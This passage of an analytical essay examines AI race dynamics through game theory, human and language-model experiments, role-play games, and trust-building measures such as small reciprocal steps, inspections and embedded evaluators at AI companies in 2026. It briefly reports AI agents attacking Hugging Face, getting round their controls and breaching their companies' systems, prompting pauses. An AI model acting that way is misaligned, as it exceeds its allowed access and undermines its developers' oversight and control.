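At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a fixed maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version. With a maximum of 60%, a winner that chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser always kept its points from the individual rounds.

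### Which game the players were in

A single round is a deadlock, because T is 2.4, P is 2, R is 1 and S is 0.6. Over a whole race, the risk of a setback changes the payoffs. The table uses Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas to show the expected points from an average race if each player chooses Safe or Unsafe at the start and never changes.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Critical belief |
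|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | None |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 68% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game | 3% |

Mutual safety pays more than mutual unsafety once the maximum risk is above 13%. From there to about 52%, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 52% and 92%, mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both equilibria, and above 92% only mutual safety is. The 60% and 90% versions are both assurance games, but choosing safety takes much more trust in the 60% version. The risk-dominant equilibrium switches from mutual unsafety to mutual safety at a maximum risk of about 66%. In the 90% version, a player who expects an unsafe rival gains only 1.4 points, less than three pence, by being unsafe too.

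Always playing Safe is never an equilibrium when players can switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. If a rival always plays Safe in a nine-round race, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% version, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback, so it can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

Fernández Domingos and Han add two plans that copy the rival's last move, one starting with Safe and the other with Unsafe. In the 90% version, the only equilibrium is for both players to start with Safe and then copy. In the 10% and 60% versions, both players play Unsafe throughout in every equilibrium. Being able to respond to the rival made restraint easier to sustain in the pacing model, but that race had no finish line, whereas here a lead of half a step when the race stops is worth 100 points.

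### What the players did

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main questions: whether people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and whether people who take more risks elsewhere would play Unsafe more often. They found neither effect. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% version and 56.4% in the 90% version. Before the race, each person also chose one of six gambles as a measure of their attitude to risk, but this choice did not predict how they played.

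The first result is striking because the critical belief fell from 68% to 3%, and people in ordinary stag hunt experiments generally cooperate more when the critical belief is lower. Perhaps the players responded to each other instead of following a fixed plan, or found the overall payoffs too hard to work out from the rules. They had passed a test on the rules, but it takes some calculation to see that Unsafe, which gives a higher payoff in every round, is a poor plan for the whole race.

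Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, after seeing that players weren't behaving as their original model predicted. Players in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was significantly higher than in the other two versions in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that allow for personal characteristics and for the influence partners have on each other. The mix of players also differed between versions, with South Africans making up 69% of players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

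The remaining findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing the data. The clearest is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the main regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move. In a regression that lets each pair have its own general level of risk-taking, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that settled early into a shared habit.

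The evidence that people take risks because they are behind is weaker, although the paper's title makes that claim. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That estimate is barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated relationship is reversed, and those further ahead were more likely to choose it again. The effect of a lead is hard to separate from its cause, because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

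The experiment can show how people respond to a rival's visible moves when the rules are clear and the stakes are small, but not how much of their unsafe play came from competition, because every player had a rival and the experimenters never varied how competitive the race was. It also leaves out a disaster that harms both sides, which is what makes an AI race an assurance game in most of the models above. In the experiment, only the winner lost its earnings in a setback, so a player who fell behind was safe. A government that loses an AI race could still be harmed if the winner's system escaped control.

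### AI models in the same race

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same race to seven language models, with each model playing copies of itself. Five of the seven are smaller, cheaper versions from OpenAI and Google, although the paper's subtitle refers to frontier models. The other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

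The next table shows how the share of Unsafe choices changed with the maximum risk. The human figures leave out the first round, and Pham and colleagues don't give this breakdown for the Claude models.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
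| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Neither people nor AI models follow the theory closely. In Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, where successful plans spread by imitation, players who respond strongly to payoffs would choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The model matches the human data best when payoffs have almost no effect on imitation.

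Claude Opus 5 came closest to switching cleanly from Unsafe to Safe as the risk rose. It chose Unsafe almost always in the 10% version and almost never in the 90% version. Its average of 33% Unsafe across the versions over the first five rounds suggests that it mostly played Safe in the 60% version too. Two players who could make a binding agreement would choose the same way, because both playing Unsafe gives them a slightly higher payoff at 10%, and both playing Safe gives them a much higher one at 60% and 90%. But two copies of a model with the same instructions tend to make the same choice, so unlike two governments, they can avoid the danger of being the only one to play Safe without having to trust each other.

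People varied much more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns. People produced all 11, whereas all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two and 95% of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. A rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 did next, whereas GPT-5-nano's moves were best predicted by its position in the race. A simulation that replaced people with copies of one model could match average human behaviour but miss the unusual players, whose conduct may decide whether an agreement lasts.

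Pham and colleagues told models to act as company executives with different attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. In the human data, measured risk attitudes had almost no correlation with Unsafe play. The models' choices therefore reflect the description they received more than any settled preference.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that isn't among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and read the payoffs for one round perfectly. But it correctly worked out the state of a race from its history only 37% of the time, and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but the paper doesn't give matching results for them.

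### More than two AI companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. With more companies, each gets a smaller share of the prize if all are safe, but a company that is the only unsafe one still wins the whole prize. We can measure the effect of this by extending the calculation for fixed plans to larger groups.

| Companies | Mutual safety is an equilibrium if the maximum risk exceeds | Unsafe choices, GPT-5-nano | Unsafe choices, GPT-5.4-nano |
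|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 52% | Not comparable | Not comparable |
| 3 | 69% | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 78% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 83% | 22% | 84% |

Adding a third company turns the 60% version from an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, while the 90% version remains an assurance game even with five companies. If the models were responding to these incentives, they should have chosen Unsafe much more often at 60% than at 90%. With five companies, however, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 21% of the time at 60% and 24% at 90%, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 87% of the time at 60% and 85% at 90%.

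Large groups cooperate less in weakest-link experiments, but in Pham and colleagues' races neither model became steadily less cooperative as the group grew. This is poor evidence that group size doesn't matter, because there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk. The two-player races also ran under different conditions, so they can't be compared directly with the larger ones. Adding companies also changed the payoffs in each round and made the instructions longer.

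GPT-5.4-nano behaved much the same in every position in the race, but GPT-5-nano's choices varied with its position. Without a character description, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was alone in last place, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With a bold character description, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. Pham and colleagues think this reversal may arise because a company that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be leading, a problem that also affects the human data.

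### Dilemmas told as stories

In the races above, players see the rules and the points. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 15 language models on 1,535 stories about dangerous situations, each written to have the payoffs of a particular game. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote the stories from a public catalogue of AI risks and screened them for quality. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or rush to deploy them, while a rival faces the same decision. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast chose to rush deployment.

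On average, the models reached the best joint outcome in 47% of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57% of the stag hunts. Results differed far more between models than between the two games.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |

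Only Gemini 3 Flash behaved roughly as game theory predicts, rarely cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and usually cooperating in the stag hunt. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated more often in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. They may be treating the prisoner's dilemma as a moral question and the stag hunt as a question of risk. If so, turning an AI race into an assurance game could make these models less willing to recommend restraint.

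The wording of the problem also mattered. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the best joint outcome became about 11 percentage points less common in the two games they compared, the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken. When they gave only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemmas, without the stories, the models chose the self-interested option 91% of the time. A model might give an official opposite advice on the same dilemma depending on whether the official described it in terms of strategy or public safety.

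Cobben and colleagues also tried five additions to the stories. Without them, the six models reached the best joint outcome 62% of the time. Telling the models that a trusted mediator had privately recommended an action to each side raised this to about 93%, while telling them that the two sides had signed a contract raised it by only three percentage points overall. In Chicken, the contract increased the share of games in which both sides pressed on to disaster from 6% to 38%, and an exchange of non-binding messages increased it to 26%. Trust encourages racing in Chicken, so a pact that helps in an assurance game can be dangerous in Chicken.

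As in the race experiment, each model mostly played against itself. Pairing different models lowered the rate of good outcomes by six points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. The stories also describe one-off choices, and all 15 models are older than their makers' best current ones. The benchmark is most useful as evidence of what a model might recommend to someone who describes a dilemma to it. It provides little evidence of what a government would then do, since the government could ignore the advice, check the facts or call its rival.

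### Role-playing the race

Intelligence Rising, the game behind Gruetzemacher and colleagues' account of trust and deception, gives its players much more freedom. Four teams usually play, two as governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, the teams divide their research effort and invent up to two policy actions, and they can keep their decisions secret. A facilitator decides the outcomes. If a team builds a radically transformative AI, one that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, a dice roll usually determines whether it is safe.

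Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Five were held at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. The other 38 were held for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student societies and four groups from AI companies. A typical game had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to work in those fields.

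The facilitators describe frequencies in words and give no counts. When all research was public, companies almost always ended up racing. Direct competition between states occurred in a large minority of games and often required governments to take over their companies. Players who portrayed national leaders realistically often began negotiating near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to reach terms both governments could accept. When they did reach a hasty agreement, one side often broke it, leading to cyberattacks or military action in the last minutes. The best results came from agreements with strong inspections that players had begun to build early, though the dice could still end those games in disaster.

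These descriptions are weak evidence for how often a real race would start or an agreement would fail. The designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted first, and the option of secret research made deception easy. The evidence comes from the memories of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, judged the players' actions, and wrote the paper with one colleague. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also compared notes between games, so their impressions aren't independent. Even exact counts would only show what people interested in AI do under these rules in an afternoon, with nothing at stake.

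The games are better evidence of what could happen, because players can do things that a two-choice model leaves out. In many games, the race had more than one winner because multiple teams reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In others, the losing side used military force to stop the leader from deploying its system. American companies usually sided with Washington and Chinese companies with Beijing, which brought the number of independent players closer to two.

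Running the games also made the facilitators more worried that a race could lead directly to war, and more willing to accept that China might reach advanced AI first, provided an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They now think a good outcome often depends on a guarantee that democratic and undemocratic governments will both keep their autonomy. Such a guarantee would raise S if the side holding back believed it.

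## Building trust in small steps

In the role-playing games, the best results came from agreements that players had begun to build early. A side can start building one by holding back first and letting its rival watch, by holding back a little at a time, or by letting outsiders check what it is doing.

### Going first

Suppose A chooses first and B sees A's choice before making its own. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, working out what B will do in each case and then what A should do knowing this.

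Suppose A moves first in an assurance game with R = 10, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. If B sees A restrain, B gets 10 by restraining and 5 by racing, so it restrains. If B sees A race, B gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing, so it races. A therefore gets 10 by restraining and 1 by racing, so it restrains. When both sides choose at once, mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large R is. When A moves first, mutual racing could survive only if B would race after seeing A restrain, which B has no reason to do.

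In the prisoner's dilemma, where R is 3, B gets 3 if it matches A's restraint and 5 if it races instead. A therefore expects 0 from showing restraint first and 1 from racing, so both race.

A may not know which of these rivals it faces. Suppose B has the assurance payoffs with probability p and the prisoner's dilemma payoffs otherwise. Going first then yields 10p on average and racing yields 1, so A should go first if p is above 10%. When both choose at once, the threshold rises to 17%, because A might collect T by racing while B cooperates. A can't do this when B sees its move before choosing. If S is −50, the threshold is 85% for going first and 91% when both choose at once.

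This works only if B sees the restraint and A can't secretly undo it once B has followed. A company that announces a pause but keeps training in a data centre nobody visits hasn't taken a useful first step, since a rival can't see that progress.

### Dividing restraint into steps

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling suggested a way to make the first move less risky. In his example, two parties each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays first might be cheated. If they pay in small instalments instead, each can test the other's good faith without ever risking more than one instalment.

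The same can be done with restraint in a race. Divide it into k equal steps, each of which carries 1/k of every payoff, and suppose that after any breach both sides race for the rest of the game. A thinks that with probability p, B will restrain throughout, and that otherwise B will race from the start. If A restrains and B does too, A gains R − P over the whole series compared with racing. If B races, A loses only (P − S) ÷ k before it starts racing as well. If A races on the first step while B restrains, A gains (T − P) ÷ k once and then gets nothing more than P. Restraint and racing are equally good for A when

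p(R − P) = p(T − P) ÷ k + (1 − p)(P − S) ÷ k.

With payoffs of 10, 5, 1 and 0, p equals 1 ÷ (9k − 3). The table adds two harsher cases, explained below it.

| Steps (k) | Belief needed for the first step, S = 0 | S = −50 | S = −50, and half the stakes can't be divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 91% | 91% |
| 2 | 7% | 78% | 86% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 55% | 82% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 37% | 80% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 10% | 79% |

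The required belief falls because A earns the reward for cooperation over all the steps but risks only one step at a time. Even a government that regards being left behind as a catastrophe (S = −50) can begin cooperating with 10% confidence that the other side will too, if it can divide cooperation into fifty equal steps.

The main objection is that such steps may not exist. If a lead of one step can decide the race, a single breach wins T and leaves the victim with S, however small the step. Then k drops out of the equation, and A needs the same 17% or 91% as before. The last column shows an intermediate case, in which half of what a breach can win or lose is at stake on every step. Going from ten steps to fifty then makes almost no difference. Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of a few months might be decisive. If he is right, small steps would probably help little late in the race. They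 should help more early on, when a month's lead matters little, or between companies whose profits fall gradually when they fall behind.

A also needs more confidence towards the end. When only one step is left, no future cooperation remains to protect, so A needs 17% confidence again. With ten steps and S at 0, it needs 1% for the first, 7% for the ninth and 17% for the tenth. These levels are easy to reach if B's good behaviour has raised A's confidence along the way. In a prisoner's dilemma, no amount of confidence is enough for the last step. Each side knows that the other will race on it, so neither has a reason to hold back on the step before, and the agreement unravels back to the start. Small steps can therefore help two sides that would both honour the whole agreement, but they can't sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma unless neither side knows which step will be the last.

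### Osgood's announced concessions

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a Cold War policy of small steps in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a series of modest concessions in advance and carries them out on schedule. It invites its rival to respond in kind, but the early concessions don't depend on a response. Each concession should be easy for the rival to check, and none should weaken the state's ability to retaliate. If the rival reciprocates, the next concessions are larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the state resists that attempt and leaves the offer open.

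Unlike in the calculation above, a player using GRIT forgives a rival that ignores the first few steps, which matters because a frightened rival may suspect a trick. In the example with ten steps and S = 0, suppose A holds back alone for three steps. A ends up with 7 if B joins for the other seven steps and 0.7 if B never joins, compared with 1 if A races from the beginning. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if there is at least about a 5% chance that B will join after those three steps. Plous's experiment also supports starting generously, since unconditional cooperation at the start worked best with players who only seemed hostile.

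With S at −50, A loses 15 over the same three steps, and it would do better to race even if it were certain that B would join on the fourth. Osgood's rule about retaliation deals with this problem. A state that keeps its deterrent loses little when its rival ignores a concession, so S stays close to P. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer is to slow down while keeping its models, chips and staff ready to resume, but this protects it only if the rival can't win in the meantime.

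### Steps that a deceiver will copy

A rival that intends to cheat later has good reason to behave well at first. The political scientist Andrew Kydd models this problem in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005). He defines trust as the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In his two-round model of reassurance, a concession in the first round can build trust for the second if it is a costly signal, meaning one that a trustworthy state would make and an untrustworthy one would not. Kydd uses the model to explain how Mikhail Gorbachev's concessions, including large cuts to Soviet forces in Europe, changed Western minds at the end of the Cold War.

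The running examples show how large such a concession has to be. Suppose everyone knows that A has the assurance payoffs, while B has either those or the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma (R = 3). Restraint comes in two steps, with a share α of the stakes in the first. If B has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs and races at once, it gets 5α on the first step and 1 − α on the second, because A then races too. If it restrains first and races on the second step, it gets 3α + 5(1 − α). It therefore does better by restraining first, as a B with assurance payoffs would, whenever α is below two thirds.

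A small first step is safe for A but easy for a deceitful B to imitate. If the step covers a tenth of the stakes, B gets 4.8 by imitating a peaceful rival and 1.4 by racing at once. It therefore imitates, A learns nothing, and A must still be 17% sure that B is peaceful to take the second step. If the first step covers two thirds of the stakes, only a peaceful B will take it, but A must be about 10% sure that B is peaceful before risking that much, or 84% sure if S is −50. For a government that fears defeat most, a step large enough to expose a deceiver is therefore almost as dangerous as trusting the rival completely.

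Imitation does little harm when the steps are equal. If a deceitful B cooperates for nine steps out of ten and races on the last, A gets 9 instead of 10. It is dangerous when the last steps matter much more than the first, which is likely if AI becomes more decisive as it approaches superintelligence.

A better signal would hurt a deceiver more than an honest side. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock lists cost and "fakeability" among the things to consider about any signal that an AI company sends. She notes that a company can send a low-cost signal without changing what it does, while a high-cost one may be incompatible with competitive success. Allowing inspections may avoid both problems, because a company with no secret training run would lose some privacy, while a company that has one would lose the run.

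How much a rival can learn from this depends on how much the inspectors can see. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is sincere. If nine in ten sincere companies would accept searching inspections and only three in ten insincere ones would, acceptance raises the rival's belief to 25%. If the inspections are so narrow that nearly every company would accept them, the belief hardly moves. (These rates are invented.)

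### The nuclear initiatives of 1991

The closest historical example of Osgood's method began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for a treaty. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced similar measures and added a one-year halt to nuclear testing. Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, announced further cuts the following January.

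The exchange followed most of Osgood's rules. Bush announced his measures publicly and left both countries with thousands of long-range warheads, so he would have lost little if Gorbachev had ignored him. A formal agreement on the same weapons would probably have taken years.

The American and Soviet cuts to short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 are weak evidence that small steps can build trust between enemies. The two countries had signed the START treaty on long-range weapons two months earlier, and the Warsaw Pact, the target of many of the American short-range weapons, no longer existed. A failed coup in Moscow in August had also made American officials worry about who controlled the Soviet warheads. Both governments therefore had reasons to give up these weapons whatever the other did, which makes the payoffs close to those of a harmony game. The fear of losing control of a dangerous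 technology is also present in the AI race, but few governments think that advanced AI has lost its military use.

Neither side could inspect the other's cuts. American officials later complained that Russia hadn't carried out all of its promises, and outsiders still have to estimate how many short-range warheads it kept. The arrangement survived this uncertainty because a few thousand hidden warheads of this kind would not have let Russia win a war, but a hidden training run might be far more valuable.

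### Inspections that reveal too much

States rarely agree to inspections, though these seem the obvious remedy for distrust. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, attributes this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection must reveal enough to assure a rival that the state isn't cheating, but the same information can show the rival where the state's weapons are and how to defeat them. If the least intrusive inspection that would catch cheating reveals more than the inspected state can accept, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their count, these three rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

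In an AI race, inspecting a developer may also reveal how to build better AI. This problem arose in the evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others "a roadmap" for going faster and so increase the danger, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

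Using a third party makes the trade-off less severe. METR's staff saw the evidence without Anthropic's rivals seeing it. METR could also say publicly that redactions had affected its findings, and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. But rivals that read the report have to trust METR's judgment, because they can't examine the evidence themselves.

Washington and Beijing have no such intermediary, so they would have to inspect each other or create one. *The Manhattan Trap* is optimistic about inspection, arguing that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and stand apart from the rest of the economy, and that inspections have historically succeeded under those conditions. This describes a secret government programme better than it describes the AI industry in 2026. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI with the help of three unreleased models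 while selling others to the public, so an inspector would have to distinguish a dangerous project from a company's ordinary business.

An inspector could get answers from the chips that Aarne and Petrie propose without the rival seeing the work, but each side would have to believe that the other hadn't built a back door into the processor. If the two blocs can't agree on one design, they suggest that each could supply its own version of the processor for every chip, and the chip would shut down if the two versions gave different results.

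An international body would also closely examine a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance of catching at least one would be 63%, compared with about 10% for 100 chips and 0.1% for a single chip. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking the rules on training would take a large number of compromised chips, while smuggling out a finished model might take only one. Sampling, which would be only one of several layers of defence, would therefore protect much better against a secret training run than against model theft.

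### What an evaluator can measure

METR's report is also a good test of how precisely an outsider can measure a company's pace. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks on internal data and interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause, and thought AI accounted for most of the speedup. METR also reported some internal disagreement, and both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

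An estimate this loose might show that a company had halved its pace, but probably couldn't show that it had slowed by a tenth. The k-step calculation leaves out this problem. Dividing restraint into smaller steps reduces what each side risks, but makes each step harder to detect. A rival that can't tell a slowdown of a tenth from random variation can't respond to it, and cheating can go unnoticed for the same reason. Checking can also take too long. Ten steps that each waited for an 11-week investigation would take more than two years.

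Both problems are smaller if the steps are things an inspector can observe directly, such as whether a particular training run has stopped or how many chips it uses. An evaluator working inside the company can notice these at once. Judging whether a company has crossed a more abstract line is harder. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

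### Pledges and pauses by the companies

In 2026 the leading companies made several moves that could count as first steps. A rival has reason to respond to such a move if it required a sacrifice that a less sincere company wouldn't have made, and if the rival can see that the company carried it out.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the version introduced in February no longer required a pause when the company lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is roughly the policy one would expect from a player with assurance payoffs and little trust in its rivals, since a player that pauses alone gets S. The change was also more honest than keeping a promise that Anthropic might have broken when it mattered.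 But it showed competitors that the company would revise a commitment once keeping it looked like a disadvantage, which gave them a reason to trust its next one less.

The next one came on 12 September, in Amodei's essay calling for a slower pace. He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators continuous, "employee-like" access to check its safety practices, and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now" (text in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Like Osgood's initiatives, the commitment was public, one-sided and meant to invite others to follow. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match it. Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI also supported the call for a slowdown, while Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

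Within five weeks, on 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The six METR team members had company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), writing in Japanese for Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

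OpenAI's response took nine weeks and was narrower. On 16 November, the company named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research would send six people for four months to look for signs that models were working against their developers. Transluce would spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. METR would examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire would analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

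Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must inform the company before any substantive conversation with others. No assessor can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain these limits in public, which at least lets a rival learn how much the assessors were unable to see.

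Three safety employees fired by OpenAI said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. He called Altman's promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

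Altman's reply was therefore real but smaller than the step it answered. Under Osgood's rules, Anthropic would keep its evaluators and delay any larger concession until OpenAI closed the gap. OpenAI's step also reveals less about its intentions because the company acted under pressure, and one that wanted only to satisfy the government would have done much the same. California sued OpenAI that week over its loss of control of AI agents, and OpenAI itself linked the assessments to its promises under the White House Accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported.

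It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up by taking this step. Gyges argues that METR is no real check, because it has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the company, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two already have a joint business group (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). METR, by contrast, lives on donations and takes no payment from the AI companies, although they have given it access and free use of their models (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). METR reported publicly in November that Anthropic had doubled its pace just as Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. The study began before the September pledge, but the unflattering finding came out when Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public.

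A rival would care most about that finding. Inviting inspectors was a useful step, but they confirmed that Anthropic had not slowed down. Amodei could still be sincere, because a company that would happily slow down with others still races while the others race. But nobody had yet taken the first step by slowing down. METR's presence inside both companies could help with that. If they allowed it, METR could tell each company whether the other had kept to an agreed limit, much as the mediator informs both players in the e-mail game.

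Some companies did stop work in 2026. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another agent got round its controls, OpenAI halted most work involving tool use on its most capable models. These pauses were a greater sacrifice than any pledge, and a company that cared only about winning would probably have made fewer of them. But the companies paused because their own systems had misbehaved, and they didn't ask rivals to do the same. Anthropic's pause resembles OpenAI's because both had discovered breaches by their agents, so the resemblance isn't evidence that one was responding to the other. Outsiders also had to rely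 mostly on the companies' own word that the work had stopped.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The September agreement between the United States and China was a small step. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. They name the talks differently but make the same promises: an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another meeting in the autumn and the incident channel. Neither government agreed to slow down. By the k-step calculation, this is a sensible place to begin, because a side that is cheated on a promise to talk loses almost nothing. For the same reason, a government determined to win would also have signed.

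A working incident channel could tell the two governments more. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that one likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Admitting that an American or Chinese agent had broken into the other's systems would be embarrassing and might invite retaliation. A government that admitted it before the other side found out would therefore be signaling its sincerity, since an insincere government would rather avoid doing so. Triolo adds that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information, which is a smaller version of Coe and Vaynman's problem.

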